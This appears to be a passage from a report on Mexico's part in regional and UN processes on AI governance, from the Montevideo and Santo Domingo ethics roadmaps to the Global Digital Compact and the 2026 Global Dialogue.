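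A country could take part in the summit without subscribing to its declaration. MinTIC's planning note lists subscribing as a separate aim, and the programme set aside 15 minutes on the second morning for adopting the declaration.

The delegate's status may not fully explain why Mexico is missing from the list. The programme also named ministers from Venezuela and from Trinidad and Tobago, and neither country is listed. Those ministers may have stayed away or declined to endorse the text. Mexico's government may also have been reluctant to take on new commitments with less than two months left in office. But nothing suggests that Mexico objected to the text, most of which repeats aims it had accepted in Santiago.

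### Montevideo: the first roadmap

The second summit of the main process opened on 3 October 2024. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the ministers approved a roadmap, made the working group a permanent forum for dialogue and agreed to hold a summit every year. Uruguay took over from Chile as the group's leader, with UNESCO and CAF as the technical secretariat. The declaration also emphasizes that each country can set its own AI policy according to its interests and priorities, so a government could support the whole process without changing its domestic policy.

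The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) has five priority areas and 11 planned products:

- **Governance and regulation.** A map of the region's AI rules, a method for drafting regulation and supervising compliance, and a subgroup on disinformation that AI amplifies, especially around elections.
- **Skills and the future of work.** A framework for AI literacy, and workshops for government leaders.
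- **Protection of vulnerable groups.** A guide to taking gender into account in digital policy, and a study of racism and discrimination in AI for public security.
- **Environment.** A guide to using AI for disaster risk and conservation, and a study of the water, electricity and emissions that AI itself requires.
- **Infrastructure.** A study of the demand for high-performance computing, and recommendations on governing the data that train algorithms.

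Nine of the 11 products were documents. The countries gave themselves 12 months for all of them except the data recommendations, which they expected to take longer. The working group was to check progress twice a year and report to the next summit.

Some of this would have been useful in Mexico. UNESCO and CAF offered to help any country that asked to apply the method for drafting regulation, and the Mexican Congress had dozens of AI initiatives pending. The study of public security would have dealt with one of the main worries of Mexico's GPAI experts. But it is not known whether Mexico asked for help or contributed to any of the products.

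It is not known whether Mexico attended the Montevideo summit. The declaration names no countries, and there is no known attendance list. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) and Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) both give a total of 20 participants without naming them. Mexico had signed in Santiago a year earlier, but that does not show that it came to Montevideo. President Sheinbaum had taken office two days before the opening, so Mexico could have sent an official from the new government, a diplomat from its embassy, or nobody.

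The proposed council does not appear in the Montevideo declaration. The working group had been a step towards it, but the ministers now treated the group as the lasting body and told it to write its own terms of reference. A permanent group of focal points was easier to agree on than a new intergovernmental organisation, which would have needed membership rules and probably a budget. But it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether Mexico belongs to the group than it would have been with a council, which would presumably have had a list of members.

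### The other Santiago Declaration

Mexico's participation is much better documented for the meeting a month later. On 7–8 November 2024 CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, held its ministerial conference on the information society. CEPAL's *Informe de la Novena Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2025) lists all the participants. Norma Solano Rodríguez, national coordinator of digital transformation at the ATDT, led a Mexican delegation of eight. The others were two officials from the infrastructure ministry, four embassy staff and Ulises Canchola, by then the SRE's special envoy for emerging technologies.

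The conference approved eLAC2026, a digital agenda for the region, through CEPAL's *Declaración de Santiago* (2024). Six of its 38 objectives deal with AI and other emerging technologies. Under the agenda, governments should set up ethical frameworks for AI, train people to work with it, use it in health and education, and cooperate internationally, including on national AI strategies. Another objective is to expand computing capacity to strengthen digital sovereignty. The agenda's working groups are separate from the one on AI ethics.

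So the new government could send a sizeable delegation to a regional digital meeting within six weeks of taking office. But no Mexican official spoke on any of the five panels, and Mexico won no seat on the bureau that supervises the agenda. The bureau's rules give two places to Central America and Mexico, but the conference elected seven countries from the Caribbean and South America.

### Santo Domingo: the second roadmap

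The third summit, the first due under the annual schedule, took place almost nine months late. In September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave its dates as 2–3 October, but it was held on 25–26 June 2026. The reason for the delay is unclear. In response, the ministers again established annual summits.

They also approved a roadmap for 2026–2027, with the same five areas and another 12-month deadline. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists the main outputs:

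- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI;
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation;
- an open online course on gender and AI policy;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and on data sandboxes.

The working group became the permanent body that coordinates and monitors all this. DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that its presidency had passed to the Dominican Republic for 2026–2027. Chile, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic have now each led the group. The OECD's account of the declaration does not mention a council. No government seems to have announced that it was dropping the idea of a council, but nearly three years after Santiago the working group has in effect replaced it.

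It is difficult to tell what the first roadmap delivered. In the declaration, the governments credit it with progress on regional instruments for AI governance, but they were judging their own work, and the OECD's summary does not break their assessment down by product. They also described the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation, which implies that the first had mostly produced plans. Several subjects carried over into the new roadmap. The 2024 disinformation subgroup returned as a group of specialists, a course followed the gender guide, and computing infrastructure was still a matter for study. This overlap does not prove that the first roadmap failed, since a follow-up could mean that the earlier product succeeded. But without a public account of the 11 products, there is little reason to assume that the countries finished them.

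One of the few references to the roadmap in Mexican records comes from Congress. In October 2025 the deputy Marcela Guerra Castillo (2025) reported on a forum of Ibero-American legislators promoted by CAF and the parliamentary network ParlAmericas. She describes the forum's work on harmonised regulation as in line with the roadmap. Her report shows that a Mexican legislator knew of the roadmap, but the forum was not one of the 11 products, and the report does not show that any ministry was working on them.

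In SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, welcomed the regional agreement but objected that it left out the word "sovereignty". Lecumberry, who did not attend the summit, defines sovereignty as using knowledge generated by and for the region. The omission is noticeable because the Montevideo declaration had presented the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty. Civil society still raised the subject in a regional position paper published by Globethics (2026), which called for fair, sovereign and inclusive governance of AI. The paper drew on 30 organisations and academic institutions from ten countries, and some of these groups met in Santo Domingo the day before the summit.

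What governments plan to do matters more than a word in a non-binding text, and the roadmap's plans are open to a similar objection. Its infrastructure outputs are a standard, studies and workshops, which may help countries plan but will not supply the computing capacity the region lacks.

The new disinformation group can collect evidence and help governments respond, but it should not be expected to find a way to separate true from false output in generative AI. Luciana Benotti, a language-model specialist at Argentina's National University of Córdoba, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to do this.

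Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in Latin America, said the best indicator of the process's success is how many countries turn their commitments into public policy, not how many documents they produce. Mexico's national AI plan came out two months before the summit, but it is unclear whether the regional process influenced it.

It is unclear whether Mexico attended the Santo Domingo summit, as it is for the one in Montevideo. SciDev.Net reports more than 20 delegations but doesn't name them. Mexico was interested in regional cooperation on AI that summer, though this doesn't show that it attended. At the UN meeting that the SRE organised in July, science minister Rosaura Ruiz called on the region's countries to cooperate in turning knowledge into innovation, according to Secihti.

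### A second Madrid declaration

Sovereignty was on the agenda again in November 2026, when ministers from the Ibero-American countries met in Madrid. They launched an AI alliance to strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The accompanying declaration sets out 13 priorities for safe, ethical and responsible AI, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).

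The agreement was broad, but Argentina and Paraguay, which had both signed in Santiago in 2023, dissociated themselves from it. Mexico was not reported to have done so, but this does not show that it supported the agreement, since a country that sent nobody would not have needed to dissociate itself.

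## What has Mexico argued for on AI at the United Nations?

Mexico's record on AI at the UN predates most of the agreements described so far. In November 2018 the General Assembly adopted resolution 73/17, on how rapid technological change affects the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Mexico supported the resolution, but it is unclear whether it led the drafting or backed a text others had written. López Obrador took office days later, and his government kept the same approach.

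Mexican diplomats have since tended to treat AI as one new technology among several. *México en los Organismos Internacionales en Ginebra* (Méndez, Escobar Bautista et al., 2023), a collection of essays by diplomats posted to Geneva, mentions it alongside quantum computing, human enhancement and geoengineering. In a document circulated at the United Nations in 2024, Mexico likewise described the debate on AI as part of a wider conversation about rapid technological change. By then governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, which would deal with AI directly.

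### The Compact's provisions on AI

UN members adopted the Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation. The Compact is non-binding and covers only the non-military domain, so Mexico argues about autonomous weapons in a separate disarmament debate, for example in *Intervención de México en el debate temático* (2025), a statement by its Permanent Mission to the UN.

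AI governance is the last of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. In the Compact, governments committed to creating an independent scientific panel, with members from different disciplines and regions, to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They also committed to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet alongside existing UN conferences. Governments left the rules for both to later negotiations, led by one developed and one developing country.

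The third element is capacity building: helping countries, especially developing ones, to use, build and govern AI. The Compact encourages partnerships that would give them access to open models, training data and computing power. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary funding options for this, taking into account an earlier idea for a Global Fund on AI. They promised no money, and they agreed to carry out the whole Compact in line with their own national policies and priorities.

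### Mexico's requests

Mexico responded to an outline of the Compact in a speech of less than three minutes at an informal consultation on 29 February 2024. The official record is a video, but Digital Watch has published two written accounts. Its *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) sorts the requests by theme and names the countries behind each. Its *Global Digital Compact* (2024) covers the session speaker by speaker, but software generated it from the recording, and Digital Watch does not guarantee its accuracy.

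The accounts agree on much of what Mexico wanted, but explainability and local languages appear only in the thematic summary, and environmental sustainability appears only in the automatic summary. The table compares the main requests with the text that governments adopted seven months later.

| Mexico's request | In the adopted Compact |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people can explain | Transparency, accountability and human oversight, but no mention of explainability |
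| Respect for fundamental rights throughout a technology's life cycle | Yes, with human rights due diligence |
| Digital public goods open to everyone | Yes, including open-source software, open data and open AI models |
| Local languages, including in AI | Yes, as linguistic diversity and multilingualism in AI systems |
| Gender equality | Yes, as a general principle and in several commitments |
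| Inclusion of other under-represented groups | Names indigenous peoples, older people and people with disabilities, but not LGBTI people or people of African descent |
| Environmental sustainability | Yes, as a general principle and in a commitment on infrastructure and equipment |
| A pillar on research and development | No separate pillar, though research appears in several places |

Most of Mexico's requests ended up in the text, but this is little evidence of its influence, because texts like this usually include what many countries ask for. The G77 and China, the EU, the Baltic states and Nigeria also wanted digital public goods, the Portuguese-speaking countries argued for local languages, and many delegations raised gender equality.

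The requests that few others made are a better test. The thematic summary names Mexico alone for three of them: principles of transparency and cooperation, the research pillar, and explainability, though in the automatic report Bangladesh also raises explainability. The Compact includes transparency and cooperation, but not the research pillar or explainability in the form Mexico wanted.

The loss of explainability matters somewhat in practice, because a government can be transparent about using an AI system, and even publish how it works, without being able to tell someone why it turned down their application. Mexico's government returned to explainability in 2026, in the Chapultepec Principles.

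The outline contained little on AI for Mexico to respond to. Sweden's ambassador, one of the two diplomats leading the talks, explained that the AI chapter was only a placeholder while other UN discussions continued. Those discussions probably included negotiations on a US-led AI resolution, which the General Assembly adopted that March.

This helps explain Mexico's sharpest intervention. In its 2024 document, which refers to the draft of the US-led resolution, Mexico insisted that no earlier process or Assembly text should prejudge or limit the Compact. It also said the Compact had to go beyond principles. Mexico partly got its way, since the Compact created two institutions and the US-led resolution had created none. But many governments wanted concrete results, and Brazil had been more specific about what they should be. Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member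 states, observers and stakeholders (2024)* (2024), another automatic report, records Brazil's support for an international scientific body or forum on digital technology, including AI. Neither account of Mexico's speech on 29 February mentions such a body.

### How large a role for the UN?

The main disagreement in these talks was over how much of AI governance should happen at the UN. The G77 and China, the largest negotiating group of developing countries, wanted the UN to lead. The United States preferred to strengthen existing institutions and opposed the proposal for a Digital Cooperation Forum. It also wanted any sharing of technology to be voluntary. The EU also wanted to work through existing bodies, and to give companies, researchers and civil society a regular part in decisions on AI. Under the compromise in the Compact, the UN has "an important role to play" in shaping, enabling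 and supporting AI governance, which falls short of leading it.

The positions were further apart by the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026. The Group of 77 (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI and asked for financing, technology transfer and permanent support for capacity building. The US representative described voluntary cooperation between government and industry as the only approach to AI security agile enough to work, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She hoped that the spread of American AI would lead to bilateral diplomacy. The transcript contains no mention of a role for the UN, but it breaks off before the end of her speech. The EU was much warmer, welcoming the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI and offering Europe's experience with risk-based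 rules, according to the official text, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

Mexico was a founding member of the G77 in 1964 but left after joining the OECD. At the February 2024 session, Colombia, Brazil, El Salvador and Paraguay all associated themselves with the group's statement before adding their own points, while Mexico spoke only for itself. Speaking alone gives Mexico more freedom, but its requests start with only its own support, while the G77's start with the support of more than 130 countries.

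Mexico's position falls somewhere between the G77's and the EU's. Its emphasis on human rights, due diligence and gender is close to the EU's. It sounds more like the G77 on the UN, which it has called the organisation best placed to deal with global challenges, though that remark was about multilateralism in general. Neither account of the February speech records a Mexican view on whether the UN should lead on AI, and Mexico does not appear among the countries that asked for the UN to do so.

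### Other alliances

Mexico made the remark about the UN as the 2024 president of MIKTA, a consultation group it forms with Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye and Australia. Like Mexico, the group does not fit neatly into the usual division between developed and developing countries. Mexico and three of the other members belong to the OECD.

The Permanent Mission of Mexico in Geneva organised two MIKTA events on AI that year. The first, on 30 May, was a panel on how AI can make digital technology more accessible to people with disabilities. A Korean company presented an app that describes the visual world to more than 300,000 users, and an Indonesian official spoke about turning text into speech. Mexico's ambassador, Francisca Méndez, called for people with disabilities to take part in this work and for better coordination between the forums involved. She also referred to recommendations on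 transferring technology from developed to developing countries, which the G77 and the United States disagree about.

The second event, on 9 December at the World Intellectual Property Organization, dealt with how intellectual property rules could protect creators while still letting poorer countries access AI.

These events show that Mexico can bring a varied group of countries together on AI, but they are weak evidence of an alliance. The mission's report on the presidency also describes four joint MIKTA statements, on social justice, climate change, refugees and disasters. None was about AI, so the five governments did not have to agree on a position on it.

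Mexico has also endorsed statements from some of the global AI summits, which governments hold outside the UN. It endorsed the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024 and the leaders' statement in Paris in February 2025, both non-binding. It is less clear whether Mexico endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

### The panel and the first Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the Compact's two AI bodies in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, so a Mexican member would not speak for Mexico's government. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva or New York. Its subjects include safe AI, human rights, open-source development and the gaps between countries, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025).

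The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, as the United Nations (2026) had announced. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The G77 drew attention to a finding in the panel's newly published preliminary report that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in few hands. This finding is consistent with the complaint about under-representation that Mexico signed in Santiago in 2023.

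It is unclear whether Mexico gave a national statement in Geneva, or what it said there. Governments could speak in the plenary or submit a text for publication.

Other governments made specific proposals at the meeting. Chile's science minister suggested an international network of AI sandboxes with common rules. Pakistan wanted progress on the Global Fund for AI. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty. Senegal spoke for a new network of national centres that share expertise, data and computing power. Senegal listed Brazil among the participating countries but, at least in the automatic transcript, did not name Mexico. These proposals may never be adopted, but other governments can accept, reject or amend them, which is harder to do with an appeal to values.

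### The meeting in Mexico City

Mexico's position in 2026 is clearer from a regional meeting that the SRE hosted two weeks later. The meeting was part of the AI and Human Development initiative, led by the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, which held its first meeting in Cairo in June. Cuarto Poder's *Celebran en México encuentro sobre IA y desarrollo humano* (2026) reports that the second took place in Mexico City on 23–24 July. Unlike the Dialogue, the initiative did not come out of resolution 79/325, and the meeting was for discussion, not negotiation.

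Foreign minister Roberto Velasco gave the fullest recent statement of Mexico's views. According to ABC Color's *México llama a construir una IA con enfoque ético* (2026), he defended international governance of AI based on ethics, inclusion and human rights, and warned that the technology should not deepen inequalities. He wanted countries to start discussing how to regulate AI and reduce its risks. *ONU celebra en México encuentro sobre IA y Desarrollo Humano* (Dina, 2026) also reports his argument that technological development makes sense when it benefits people.

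Velasco based this on what the government calls Mexican humanism, whose values include empathy and human dignity. He also quoted Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of that May on the danger of letting an algorithm decide who is worthy when nobody takes responsibility for the decision. This is close to Mexico's 2024 concerns about explainability and rights, but Velasco presented it as a moral point. In February 2024 Mexico had named provisions it wanted in a text, whereas the press reports and Secihti's account of the 2026 speech include no request for a particular rule, institution or source of funding. The closest thing to a commitment is Mexico's support for Mohammed's initiative and its readiness to deal with AI's risks through multilateral diplomacy.

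Science minister Rosaura Ruiz was more concrete. She called for regional cooperation on innovation and wanted to steer AI's development through public infrastructure, trained people, access to knowledge and clear rules. Her examples were a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI, and Coatlicue, a planned national supercomputer. Secihti does not report any offer to share either project with the rest of the region. Such an offer would have suited the occasion, since the Compact calls for cooperation among developing countries on affordable computing and Mohammed had just urged the region to write its own agenda.

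The most definite step towards regulation that week was domestic. On 20 July, President Sheinbaum announced the start of public forums on how children and young people use social media and AI. The forums are meant to lead to a proposal for guidance and regulation.
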